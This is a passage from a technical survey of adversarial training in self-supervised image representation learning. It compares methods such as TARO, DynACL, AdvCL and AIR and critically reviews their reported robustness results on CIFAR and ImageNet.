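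For RoCL and ACL, TARO keeps the negatives in the attack but replaces the term that moves a view away from its positive with one that moves it towards the target. The table shows linear-probe accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Attack in pretraining | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Untargeted | 72.65 | 16.20 | 0.01 |
| BYOL | TARO | 84.52 | 31.20 | 22.01 |
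| SimSiam | Untargeted | 71.78 | 32.28 | 24.41 |
| SimSiam | TARO | 74.87 | 44.71 | 36.39 |
| RoCL | Untargeted | 78.14 | 42.89 | 27.19 |
| RoCL | TARO | 80.06 | 45.37 | 27.95 |
| ACL | Untargeted | 79.96 | 39.37 | 35.97 |
| ACL | TARO | 78.45 | 39.71 | 35.81 |

Pretraining with targeted attacks raised SimSiam's accuracy under AutoAttack by 12 points, which puts it level with ACL even though SimSiam uses no negatives. BYOL gained 22 points. The contrastive methods changed by less than one point under AutoAttack, probably because InfoNCE already directs the attack towards other images.

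TARO also raised SimSiam's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100, from 13.34% to 22.18%. RoCL with TARO reached only 18.91% under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 46.54%, compared with 36.02% for SimSiam. When Kim, Ha and colleagues froze the encoders trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted classifiers for CIFAR-10, TARO raised SimSiam's robust accuracy from 11.24% to 25.44% and lowered its clean accuracy by almost three points.

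The comparison may not completely isolate the effect of the attack. The paper describes the SimSiam baseline only as "naïve adversarial training", so the baseline's training loss may also differ from TARO's three-part loss.

### A random target does most of the work

A target chosen at random from the batch raised SimSiam's accuracy under PGD from 32.28% to 42.85%. Choosing the target with TARO's selection rule raised it to 44.71%, so about 85% of the gain came from having a target at all. For RoCL, a random target added only about half a percentage point, and the selection rule added another two.

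Random targets probably work well because nine out of ten images in CIFAR-10 belong to a different class from the original. The most similar image is a worse target in this respect because it may well belong to the same class, and confusing two images of the same class doesn't cause a classification error.

Kim, Ha and colleagues checked which targets the rule chose for pictures of aeroplanes. A supervised robust network classified about a third of the targets as ships or birds, the two classes it most often confused with aeroplanes. Choosing evenly among the ten classes would give a fifth. The rule therefore favours classes that are easily confused with aeroplanes, but most targets still come from other classes.

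The similarity part of the score contributes more to robustness than the entropy part. With similarity alone, SimSiam reached 44.59% under PGD and 36.12% under AutoAttack, almost the same as with the full score. With entropy alone, it reached 40.35% under PGD, less than with a random target, although its clean accuracy was the highest at 78.43%. These results support choosing a similar target more than they support requiring the target to be ambiguous as well.

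A visualisation of the features fits the explanation that untargeted attacks go in unhelpful directions. Images attacked without a target stayed near the clean images of their class, while images attacked with TARO lay near the class boundaries. These plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances, so the accuracy figures are stronger evidence.

The paper also offers the theoretical explanation that an attack without negatives produces smaller perturbations than a contrastive or targeted attack. Its theorems concern a simplified linear encoder. But for such an encoder with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, changing every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, with suitable signs, already maximises the distance from the original. No other attack within the budget can make a larger perturbation, so the theorem's strict inequality can't hold in this case. The analysis of the targeted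 attack also maximises the distance from the target, whereas TARO minimises it. The attacks are better understood as differing in direction than in size.

### Do feature attacks stand in for label attacks?

At test time, the attacker has the true label and a trained classifier. Resistance to an ideal untargeted attack is enough for a robust classifier if the classes are far enough apart. It isn't necessary, though, because the classifier can ignore shifts in harmless directions.

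For targeted attacks the relation is reversed. If an attacker can make an image's features equal to those of another image, every classifier on top of the encoder must give both images the same answer. The features don't even have to match exactly. If they come within a distance $\eta$ of the target's features, a linear classifier assigns the target's predicted class $c$ whenever

$$(w_c-w_j)\cdot f(x')+b_c-b_j>\|w_c-w_j\|\,\eta\qquad\text{for every other class } j .$$

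A robust classifier therefore needs an encoder that resists such close matches with images of other classes. But this isn't enough, because an attacker who knows the label only has to cross the nearest decision boundary, which may be much closer than any target image.

An untargeted attack can work very poorly as a substitute in training. Kim, Ha and colleagues trained BYOL against such attacks for 800 epochs, and it still misclassified practically every image under AutoAttack.

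RoCL's transfer tests are weak evidence that contrastive attacks are better than label-based ones. Contrastive perturbations lowered a supervised robust network's accuracy to 47.25%, while ordinary PGD with labels, computed on the RoCL encoder and a linear classifier, lowered it only to 69.83%. But when Kim and colleagues doubled the budget, the label-based attack lowered accuracy to 48.99%, while the contrastive attack got no stronger. Something other than the perturbation may therefore explain part of the contrastive result.

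### Attacks that ignore the downstream task

Some attackers have no labels either. Many developers build classifiers on public encoders, so an attacker may know the encoder but not the classifier or even its task. The attacker can still change an image to give it the features of an image from another class, which Petrov and Kwiatkowska call an impersonation attack. In their examples, a linear classifier on MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder, classifies altered pictures of cats as dogs.

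Petrov and Kwiatkowska also propose ways to measure an encoder's vulnerability without labels. The "breakaway risk" is the probability that an untargeted attack moves an image's features closer to a different, randomly chosen image than to the original:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[d(f(\hat x),f(x'))<d(f(\hat x),f(x))\big],$$

where $\hat x$ is the attacked copy of $x$. A related measure, the "overlap risk", uses targeted attacks on both images of a pair and asks whether their possible features overlap. Both measures count confusion between two cats as a failure. Petrov and Kwiatkowska defend this on the grounds that an image should always be closer to its own attacked copy than to any other image. The measures therefore suit encoders whose future task is unknown, but they don't predict accuracy on any particular task.

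Petrov and Kwiatkowska report that training MoCo v2 against label-free attacks halved the success rate of impersonation attacks and tripled certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a mathematical guarantee rules out a change of prediction within a given budget. It matters here because it doesn't depend on whether a gradient-based attack has stalled.

Encoders without such training remain highly vulnerable. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, including SimCLR, BYOL and MoCoV3. Their attack matches an image's features to those of a chosen image and uses no information about the later task. They describe it as the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders, although Petrov and Kwiatkowska had described one in 2022.

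When the attacker's images and the downstream task both came from CIFAR-10, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer almost 100% of the time. When the attacker still used CIFAR-10 images but the task was to recognise animals from another dataset, the average success rate was 60.83%, ranging from 21.20% for MoCoV3 to 98.25% for an encoder trained with a supervised contrastive loss. The average rose to 97.74% when the attacker also used images from the animal dataset. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the labels or the classifier, but succeeds much more often on average with images similar to those in the task.

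## Do adversarial views and hard negatives make a model robust?

RoCL, ACL and TARO attack images during pretraining so that the network learns to resist attacks. Other methods use similar min-max training to make the pretraining task harder, in the hope of better accuracy on clean images. Qi and Shah call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial pretraining aims only at robustness. Harder tasks usually raise clean accuracy by a few points. But the main experiments on these methods don't test them against strong attacks, and most of the methods do little that would be expected to stop such attacks.

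### One adversary per image, or one for all

Qi and Shah divide adversarial pretraining methods by what they keep between training steps. "Memory-free" methods such as RoCL and ACL discard each image's perturbation after one training step. "Memory-based" methods keep a set of adversarial feature vectors, compare every image in a batch with them, and keep updating the vectors in the next batch.

Pixel attacks take more computation than feature-level adversaries. FGSM needs at least one additional forward and backward pass through the network to compute a perturbation, and PGD needs one per step. Feature vectors kept in memory can be updated directly, with no extra pass. Qi and Shah suggest that this is why researchers have mostly tested pixel attacks on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, and feature-level adversaries on ImageNet.

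This division doesn't show what a method is for. Qi and Shah list CLAE, which perturbs each image separately, among the methods developed to resist attacks. But Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), who introduced CLAE in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, state that their goal is a better representation, not robustness. Qi and Shah's results table also gives CLAE 76.70% on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained linear classifier, but in the original paper that figure is clean accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

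### Adversarial views for clean accuracy

CLAE makes an attacked copy of an augmented view and uses the two as a positive pair. The attack treats InfoNCE as a classification problem in which each image in the batch is its own class and the copies' feature vectors serve as the classifier's weights, so each copy affects the loss of every image in the batch. Raising the total loss moves a copy away from its own view and towards the views of other images, which makes it a hard positive for its own image and a hard negative for the rest.

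The attack is a single FGSM step. Ho and Vasconcelos got their best results with a step of 0.03, which is close to the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The training loss includes both attacked pairs and ordinary SimCLR pairs, and clean and attacked images go through separate normalisation layers, as in ACL.

With a linear classifier, CLAE raised SimCLR's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53.79% to 55.52%. On CIFAR-10 it made no real difference (83.27% and 83.32%). After pretraining on 100 ImageNet classes, it did better than SimCLR on seven of eight other datasets, mostly by about one point, and equalled it on the eighth.

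Stronger attacks didn't help. Replacing FGSM with PGD slightly lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, though it stayed above the SimCLR baseline, and a budget of 0.07 was usually no better than 0.03. If the goal were resistance to PGD, the stronger attack would be the priority, since Mądry and colleagues found that training with one-step attacks at large budgets gave no resistance to PGD.

Ho and Vasconcelos also fed their adversarial views to the final classifier, whose accuracy fell by only 20%. This is weak evidence of robustness because the views came from a one-step attack on the contrastive loss. They attribute the small drop to the "classifier weights" in InfoNCE, which change with every batch and make the direction of the attack uncertain. An attacker at test time, however, faces a fixed classifier and knows the label.

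### Harder negatives

A method can also make negatives harder without changing any image. MoCo, a contrastive method, takes its negatives from a queue of feature vectors computed from earlier batches. With a queue of 65,536 vectors and batches of 256, each step replaces only 1/256 of the queue, so most of the vectors come from older versions of the network.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AdCo*, replace the queue with 65,536 vectors that the program trains directly:

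$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|n_1\|=\dots=\|n_K\|=1}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(\theta;\,n_1,\dots,n_K).$$

The network's weights $\theta$ move to lower the contrastive loss, and the negatives $n_k$ move to raise it. For a batch of $B$ images with feature vectors $q_i$, the gradient for one negative is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}}{\partial n_k}=\frac{1}{B\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{B}p(n_k\mid q_i)\,q_i ,$$

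where $p(n_k\mid q_i)$ is the probability that InfoNCE gives to $n_k$ as the match for $q_i$. Each negative therefore moves towards the images that the network already confuses with it. After every step, the program scales the negatives back to length one, and this is the only limit on them. A negative doesn't have to be the feature vector of any possible image.

AdCo learns faster than MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo. After 10 epochs on ImageNet, it reached 44.4% accuracy with a linear classifier, almost five points more than MoCo v2. After 200 epochs, its lead was about one point, 68.6% to 67.5%. AdCo takes about 7% more computing time per epoch.

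The same treatment fails for positives kept in memory. Qi and Shah report that moving shared positives away from the images they should match made the representation collapse, with accuracy close to zero. Attacks on individual images avoid this, probably because the pixel budget keeps an attacked view recognisable as the same photograph, while a vector in memory has no comparable constraint linking it to an image.

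Hard-negative sampling, from Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, works with real images. It gives each negative $x^-$ for an image $x$ a weight proportional to

$$e^{\beta f(x)\cdot f(x^-)} .$$

With $\beta=1$, a negative whose inner product with the image is 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one whose inner product is 0. The method also subtracts the estimated contribution of same-class images to the loss. Yu and colleagues' hard-negative variant of RoCL applies the same idea to attacked views.

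As $\beta$ grows, the loss approaches the loss of a game in which an adversary picks the worst negatives for each image $x$. The adversary can choose only images from other classes, but these can differ from $x$ by any number of pixels. In practice, a very large $\beta$ lowered accuracy, but when Robinson and colleagues used labels to choose true positive pairs, accuracy rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. This supports their explanation that accuracy drops because the method wrongly treats some images of the same class as negatives.

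With a well-chosen $\beta$, clean accuracy was up to 7.3 points higher than SimCLR's on STL10, which has many unlabelled images, and 3 points higher on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved slightly with few negatives but did not improve with many.

Implicit feature modification, from *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), perturbs the features of each pair to stop the encoder from relying on a few easy features and ignoring the rest. In Qi and Shah's formulation, it subtracts $\epsilon z$ from the positive's vector and adds $\epsilon z$ to each negative's, where $z$ is the vector of the image being matched. If $z$ has length one, this lowers the positive's similarity by $\epsilon$ and raises each negative's by the same amount. In the earlier example with similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.44. Here $\epsilon$ is a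 distance between features and doesn't correspond to any limit on pixel changes.

### Learned views and masks

A second network can learn to produce difficult views. *Viewmaker Networks* (2020) trains a generator that perturbs images under an $\ell_1$ limit, which caps the total pixel change. According to *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Siddharth and colleagues, 2022), the generator trains against the encoder and mostly produces changes that resemble colour distortion. Combining the learned views with the usual hand-designed ones improved robustness to common image corruptions, which are not adversarial attacks.

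Shi and colleagues' own method, ADIOS, learns which parts of an image to hide. A mask generator with weights $\phi$ produces $N$ masks for each image, with values between 0 and 1 that multiply the pixels. The encoder tries to give the masked image the same features as the whole one, while the generator tries to make them differ:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathcal{L}^{(n)}(x;\theta,\phi)-\frac{\lambda}{\sin(\pi\,\bar m_n)}\Big).$$

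Here $\mathcal{L}^{(n)}$ is the SimCLR, BYOL or SimSiam loss with mask $n$ applied to one view, $\bar m_n$ is the average value of that mask, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. Without the penalty, the generator could increase the loss by hiding everything. The fraction $1/\sin(\pi\bar m_n)$ is 1 when the mask keeps half the image, 1.4 when it keeps a quarter and about 32 when it keeps 1%. The masks for one image must also add up to 1 at every pixel, so the others show, at least in part, whatever one mask hides.

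This limit does not concern small changes. Masking a pixel of value 200 changes it by 200 steps, 25 times the usual budget of 8.

Accuracy depends on which parts of an image are masked. Averaged over the three losses, accuracy on reduced-size images from 100 ImageNet classes was 59.2% with learned masks and 57.0% without masks. Random masks copied from two masked-image-modeling methods gave 43.7% and 46.4%. On the full-size images, a version of ADIOS that needs less computation raised BYOL's accuracy from 74.3% to 80.8% but lowered SimCLR's from 77.5% to 76.1%.

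Shi and colleagues also test robustness by replacing the background of each photograph to see whether the encoder relies on it. ADIOS improved accuracy by 2.5 points on average when the new background came from a random class, compared with 1.0 point on the original photographs. This suggests that the encoder depends less on backgrounds. The test includes no adversarial attack, so it doesn't show how the encoder responds to small changes spread over every pixel.

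### Why a harder task isn't enough

The table gives one clean accuracy (%) for each of the four main methods, measured with a linear classifier. Their main experiments don't include accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack.

| Method | What the adversary controls | What limits it | Clean accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAE | Pixels of one view | A maximum change per pixel value | SimCLR on Tiny ImageNet, 40.11 → 41.62 |
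| AdCo | Negative feature vectors | Vectors have length one | MoCo v2 on ImageNet, 800 epochs, 71.1 → 72.8 |
| Hard-negative sampling | Weights of real images | Images already in the batch | SimCLR on Tiny ImageNet, 53.4 → 57.0 |
| ADIOS | Masks | A penalty on hiding all or nothing | BYOL on 100 ImageNet classes, reduced size, 56.3 → 61.4 |

A model's resistance to attack depends on both the gap between classes in feature space and how far a small pixel change can move an image's features. Hard negatives mainly affect the gap. Suppose an encoder places photographs of a black cat and a black dog, each on a white sofa, 0.5 apart. They are a hard pair because their features are close, although many of their pixels differ by far more than 8/255, the most an attack may change each pixel. If training with hard negatives increases the distance to 0.8, but an attack can still move the cat's features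 1.0 towards the dog's, the attack works as well as before.

Robinson and colleagues' theory leaves the same possibility open. They prove that, against the worst possible negatives, the best encoder maps all images of a class to one point and places the points for different classes as far apart as it can. The result doesn't guarantee robustness, even though such a representation sounds ideal for it, because the proof covers only images drawn from the natural distribution, not attacked ones. It also allows encoders whose output jumps after a tiny change in the pixels.

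This problem occurs in practice with ordinary supervised training. Labels eliminate false negatives, yet the supervised network that Kim and colleagues trained without adversarial examples had no accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255.

Success at resisting attacks doesn't guarantee better clean features either. RoCL is far more robust than SimCLR, but its clean accuracy is lower.

CLAE is the most likely of the four to provide some robustness, because it perturbs pixels by about the usual amount. But its one-step attack is weak, and it has two sets of normalisation layers, so an encoder might resist attacks with one set and fail completely with the other. With an ordinary linear probe, ACL resisted attacks only when it used its adversarial layers. Testing CLAE with each set against AutoAttack would show whether it has the same limitation.

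### An adversary that corrects a loss estimate

Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) use "adversarial" in yet another sense in *Adv-SSL*. Their adversary is a matrix that removes a statistical bias from the training loss, and it doesn't change images, negatives or masks.

The bias affects methods that prevent collapse by pushing a covariance or correlation matrix of the features towards the identity matrix $I$, as Barlow Twins does. If $C$ is the true matrix, a typical penalty is $\|C-I\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $C$ and $I$. Training estimates $C$ from a small batch, and squaring turns random errors in the estimate into a positive penalty. Suppose an entry of $C$ is exactly 1, as it should be, but half the batches give 0.9 and half give 1.1. The average penalty for that entry is 0.01 instead of 0, even though the errors average to zero.

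An earlier version of the paper, *Unsupervised Transfer Learning via Adversarial Contrastive Training* (2024), gives the min-max form. It relies on the identity

$$\|C-I\|_F^2=\max_{\|G\|_F\le\|C-I\|_F}\langle C-I,\,G\rangle_F ,$$

where the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add up the results. The maximum is at $G=C-I$, so the program can compute the adversary with a formula and needs no gradient ascent. It then holds $G$ fixed while it updates the encoder. With $G$ fixed, the expression contains no square, and errors in a batch's estimate of $C$ cancel on average, provided that $G$ doesn't come from the same batch.

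In the earlier version, Duan and colleagues measured only clean accuracy. With a linear classifier, their ResNet-18 reached 68.24% on CIFAR-100, against SimCLR's 66.83%. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 49.72%, below BYOL's 51.00%, although they write that their method consistently outperforms earlier ones.

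## Why does strong data augmentation hurt robustness?

RoCL, ACL and most of their successors adopted SimCLR's loss along with its random crops and colour changes. Supervised adversarial training uses much milder augmentations, usually a shift of a few pixels and a horizontal flip. Contrastive learning needs strong distortions to learn useful features, but robustness learned on distorted images transfers poorly to ordinary test images. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) identified this conflict as the main reason label-free adversarial training lagged behind supervised training. Its method, DynACL, starts with strong augmentations and gradually weakens them during training.

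### Why contrastive learning needs strong crops

InfoNCE uses no labels showing which photographs contain cats, yet it can still bring those photographs together in feature space. Suppose tight crops from photographs of two different tabbies show almost identical fur. The encoder gives the two crops similar features, and the loss pulls each crop towards other views of its own photograph, so both photographs end up close together.

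*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) represents the effect of augmentation as a graph that links images whose augmented views overlap. Without augmentation, the graph has no links, and the network learns only to tell individual images apart. With extreme augmentation, views from different classes also overlap, and their features mix. Crops that were too weak or too strong hurt later classification.

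*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in terms of distances. Stronger augmentation brings the closest views of two images from the same class closer together, but it also moves the most different views of a single image further apart.

### What strong augmentation does to the training images

Luo and colleagues compared augmented CIFAR-10 training images with the unaugmented test images using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of data differ. The gap was about six times as large with the augmentations used in contrastive learning as with the mild ones used in supervised training. It also grew with augmentation strength when measured by perceptual similarity instead of pixel values.

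They also measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between augmented images from different classes. If two such images differ by at most 16/255 at every pixel value, the image halfway between them lies within 8/255 of both. No classifier can give that image both labels, so none can resist every attack of that size on both originals. With supervised augmentations, the smallest distance in CIFAR-10 is more than 16/255. With contrastive augmentations it is close to zero, possibly because tight crops of completely black or white regions in different photographs look identical.

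This second measurement is weaker evidence than the first. Luo and colleagues augmented each training image 50 times, giving 2.5 million views, and a single pair of black crops can bring the minimum to zero. The minimum therefore doesn't show how often views from different classes are too close. Discarding nearly blank crops during training would test whether they matter.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect on robustness directly by varying the augmentation strength $s$ in ACL from 0 (horizontal flip only) to 1 (the usual contrastive setting). A fixed strength of about 0.5 was the best compromise. With a linear probe, it reached 41.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, which closed about half the gap between standard ACL (37.62%) and supervised adversarial training (46.23%).

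Luo and colleagues confirmed that strong augmentation also harms supervised adversarial training. Kim and colleagues had already found that SimCLR's augmentations lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES by more than five points. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) gives two reasons. Augmented images differ from test images in low-level statistics, and it is hard to make a network of limited size robust on heavily transformed images. The paper proposes separate normalisation layers for simple and complex augmentations, much as ACL uses separate layers for clean and attacked images. Supervised training can also use weaker augmentations, because the labels already show which images belong together.

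Luo and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem that bounds the test loss from above by the robust training loss plus a term that grows with the gap between the two distributions. The theorem does not establish their conclusion that a very large gap guarantees poor test performance, because the actual loss may be far below the bound.

### DynACL weakens augmentation during training

DynACL lowers the strength in steps. For epoch $t$, a total of $T$ epochs and a decay period of $K$ epochs, it is

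$$s(t)=1-\left\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\right\rfloor\frac{K}{T}.$$

The loss has the same two parts as ACL's, a contrastive loss on clean views and one on attacked views, but their weights change with the augmentation strength:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DynACL}}=(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+(1+w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},\qquad w(t)=\lambda\,\big(1-s(t)\big).$$

Luo and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs with a decay period of 50 and $\lambda=2/3$, so the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. The smallest allowed crop covers a fraction $1-0.9s$ of the image. The table shows five of the twenty periods.

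| Epochs | Strength | Smallest crop area | Chance of colour change | Chance of greyscale | Weight of clean loss | Weight of adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1.00 | 10% | 80% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250–299 | 0.75 | 32.5% | 60% | 15% | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 500–549 | 0.50 | 55% | 40% | 10% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 750–799 | 0.25 | 77.5% | 20% | 5% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 950–999 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 4% | 1% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

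The colour changes also become smaller. By the end, the network trains on almost undistorted images, and the adversarial loss has more than four times the weight of the clean loss.

On CIFAR-10, the two schedules together raised ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 44.92% but lowered its clean accuracy from 79.32% to 75.76%. DynACL also borrows two features from BYOL, but its gain in robustness comes almost entirely from the schedules. Treating one side of each comparison as a constant changed little, and adding a slowly moving second network raised clean accuracy to 77.41% but left robust accuracy nearly unchanged at 45.04%.

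It's harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the augmentation and how much from the loss weights. Luo and colleagues separated the two only in networks given a short extra stage of training on pseudo-labels, as in the variant called DynACL++. With this stage but neither schedule, ACL reached 43.24% under AutoAttack. Weakening the augmentation while keeping the loss weights equal gave 44.81%, and changing the weights as well gave 46.46%, so each schedule added about 1.6 points. The extra stage may hide part of the benefit, since the two schedules together added more than seven points without it. The runs at a fixed strength of 0.5 are clearer evidence that augmentation matters by itself.

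The exact schedule makes little difference. Decay periods between 1 and 100 epochs gave 45.77% to 46.46%, again with the extra stage. Stopping the decay at a strength of 0.3 gave 45.89%, so the rest of the decay added only about half a point.

DynACL also avoided a common problem of supervised adversarial training, in which robust accuracy on test images falls if training continues too long. In Luo and colleagues' supervised network, it began to fall after about 100 epochs and eventually dropped by 12 points. DynACL was still improving after 2,000 epochs.

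### AdvCL attacks the whole image

AdvCL, from Fan and colleagues, keeps strong augmentation throughout training but doesn't apply it to the image under attack. An attacker at test time perturbs a whole photograph, so Fan and colleagues argue that perturbing small crops during training is poor preparation. They add the unaugmented image as a third view and attack only this view:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(\tau_1(x),\,\tau_2(x),\,x+\delta\big),$$

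where $\tau_1(x)$ and $\tau_2(x)$ are the usual augmented views. The contrastive loss pulls all three views together in pairs, so the two clean crops can still link images of one class.

A fourth view contains only the image's high frequencies, which represent edges and fine texture. The program computes the image's Fourier transform, removes all frequencies within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum and converts the rest back into an image. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this removes about a fifth of the frequencies, including those that describe broad areas of light and colour. Fan and colleagues chose this view because earlier work had linked high frequencies to good generalisation and to the changes that attackers make.

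The table shows linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent for different combinations of views. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD.

| Views in the loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| One attacked crop, one clean crop | 77.07 | 42.12 |
| Two attacked crops | 73.12 | 42.48 |
| Two attacked crops, two clean crops | 74.22 | 43.51 |
| Attacked whole image, two clean crops | 80.17 | 50.19 |
| The same, with low frequencies added | 79.83 | 49.51 |
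| The same, with high frequencies added | 80.85 | 50.45 |

Attacking the whole image instead of the crops accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The high-frequency view added only 0.26 points of robust accuracy, too little to establish a benefit without repeated runs. The last row matches the result for full AdvCL, which also trains on pseudo-labels, so the comparison evidently included them. Without pseudo-labels, robust accuracy was 48.89%, still well above the results for attacked crops.

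A more serious limitation is that Fan and colleagues compared these views only under PGD. In their main experiments, AdvCL led ACL by 7.6 points under PGD but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack. When Luo and colleagues retrained AdvCL with pseudo-labels from a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, it reached 37.46% under AutoAttack, slightly below ACL. That run may not be a fair test, because its clean accuracy was only 73.23%, whereas Fan and colleagues had obtained 80.34% with pseudo-labels from CIFAR-10.

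Attacking the original image has had mixed results in other methods. RoCL lost almost four points of robust accuracy when Kim and colleagues made this change, while 3SAT reported large gains under AutoAttack. The two methods use different losses, so attacking the original image may help only with certain objectives.

### Making robustness independent of the augmentation

Adversarial invariant regularization (AIR) keeps the augmentations unchanged but penalizes the model when an attack's effect depends on them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, derive it from a causal model in which each image results from content, such as the animal it shows, and style, such as its colouring. In this model, only the content determines the label, and an augmentation changes only the style. The relation between an image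 and its attacked copy should therefore be the same whichever augmentation is applied.

For augmentation $u$, let $x^u$ be the augmented view of image $x$ and $x^u_{\text{adv}}$ its attacked copy. AIR computes

$$q_u(x)=\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^u_{\text{adv}})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_k,\,x^u_{k,\text{adv}})/\tau}}\cdot\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x^u_{\text{adv}},\,x^u)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(x^u_{k,\text{adv}},\,x^u_k)/\tau}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AIR}}=\sum_x q_i(x)\log\frac{q_i(x)}{q_j(x)},$$

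where $i$ and $j$ are two random augmentations, sim compares the images' projected features and the sums over $k$ run through the batch. The first fraction compares the attacked view with the original image, and the second compares it with the clean augmented view. Xu and colleagues add this penalty to the contrastive loss, along with a version that uses no attack, and give each a weight of 0.5.

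AIR's penalty depends on how images in a batch compare with each other, so it doesn't directly require attacked features to stay close to clean ones. Suppose a batch has two images, the temperature is 0.5, and we consider only the first fraction. If both similarities are 0.8 under one augmentation and 0.4 under another, each image's share is 0.5 both times, so there is no difference to penalise. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.4 under the first augmentation but equal under the second, the first image's share changes from 0.69 to 0.5. AIR therefore penalises uneven effects of augmentation and relies on the contrastive loss to keep the features close.

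The table gives Xu and colleagues' linear-probe results in percent, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Method | Clean, without → with AIR | Robust, without → with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ACL | 78.27 → 80.03 | 37.39 → 38.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | DynACL | 75.39 → 78.08 | 45.05 → 45.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACL | 45.70 → 49.75 | 15.78 → 16.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | DynACL | 45.67 → 46.84 | 19.31 → 20.45 |
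| STL-10 | ACL | 67.90 → 68.91 | 35.80 → 36.94 |
| STL-10 | DynACL | 69.59 → 72.30 | 46.49 → 47.66 |

AIR improved every result, raising clean accuracy by up to four points but robust accuracy by at most 1.5. The small gain in robustness may partly reflect a weakness in the causal assumption. A crop that covers 10% of a photograph can leave out the animal, which changes the content as well as the style.

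Xu and colleagues also suggest that weak augmentation late in training makes DynACL overfit to the training images. They use this to explain why, with a linear probe, DynACL was less accurate than ACL on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other common corruptions. Their results only partly support this explanation. DynACL trailed ACL by 2.7 points on mildly corrupted images and by 0.3 points on severely corrupted ones, but it was already 2.9 points behind on clean images. On CIFAR-100, where the two had equal clean accuracy, DynACL was ahead under mild corruption and 1.2 points behind under severe corruption.

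Tests on other datasets provide better support. When Xu and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-100, ACL reached 32.61% clean accuracy and DynACL only 27.66%, but DynACL's accuracy under AutoAttack was still about one point higher. Weakening the augmentation seems to make the features more specific to the pretraining data but more resistant to attack.

### More crops instead of weaker ones

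*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* asks whether more views of each image can improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. It compares adversarial SimCLR, which uses two views, with an adversarial version of EMP-SSL, which uses 16. EMP-SSL has no negatives. For $C$ views it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{C}\Big[\mathrm{Tr}\big(Z_i^{\top}\bar Z\big)+\tfrac12\log\det\big(I+c\,Z_iZ_i^{\top}\big)\Big],$$

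where $Z_i$ contains the feature vectors of view $i$ for the whole batch, $\bar Z$ is their average over all views and $c$ is a constant. The first term pulls each view towards the average, and the second prevents collapse by spreading the features over many directions. PGD perturbs each view separately.

The study also compares crops of varying size with fixed-size patches. On CIFAR-10, the crops range from 9 × 9 pixels to the full 32 × 32, while the patches always cover a quarter of the image. The table gives percent accuracy with an adversarial linear probe. "Free" adversarial training saves time by repeating each batch several times and using each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights.

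| Pretraining | Epochs | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, 2 crops | 500 | 72.86 | 47.98 | 16.81 | 934 |
| SimCLR, 2 patches | 500 | 65.44 | 41.85 | 17.19 | 934 |
| EMP-SSL, 16 crops | 30 | 76.55 | 53.30 | 28.49 | 530 |
| EMP-SSL, 16 patches | 30 | 61.00 | 37.65 | 16.95 | 530 |
| SimCLR, 2 crops, free training | 167 | 70.25 | 48.34 | 24.50 | 157 |
| EMP-SSL, 16 crops, free training | 10 | 75.88 | 55.97 | 33.34 | 97 |

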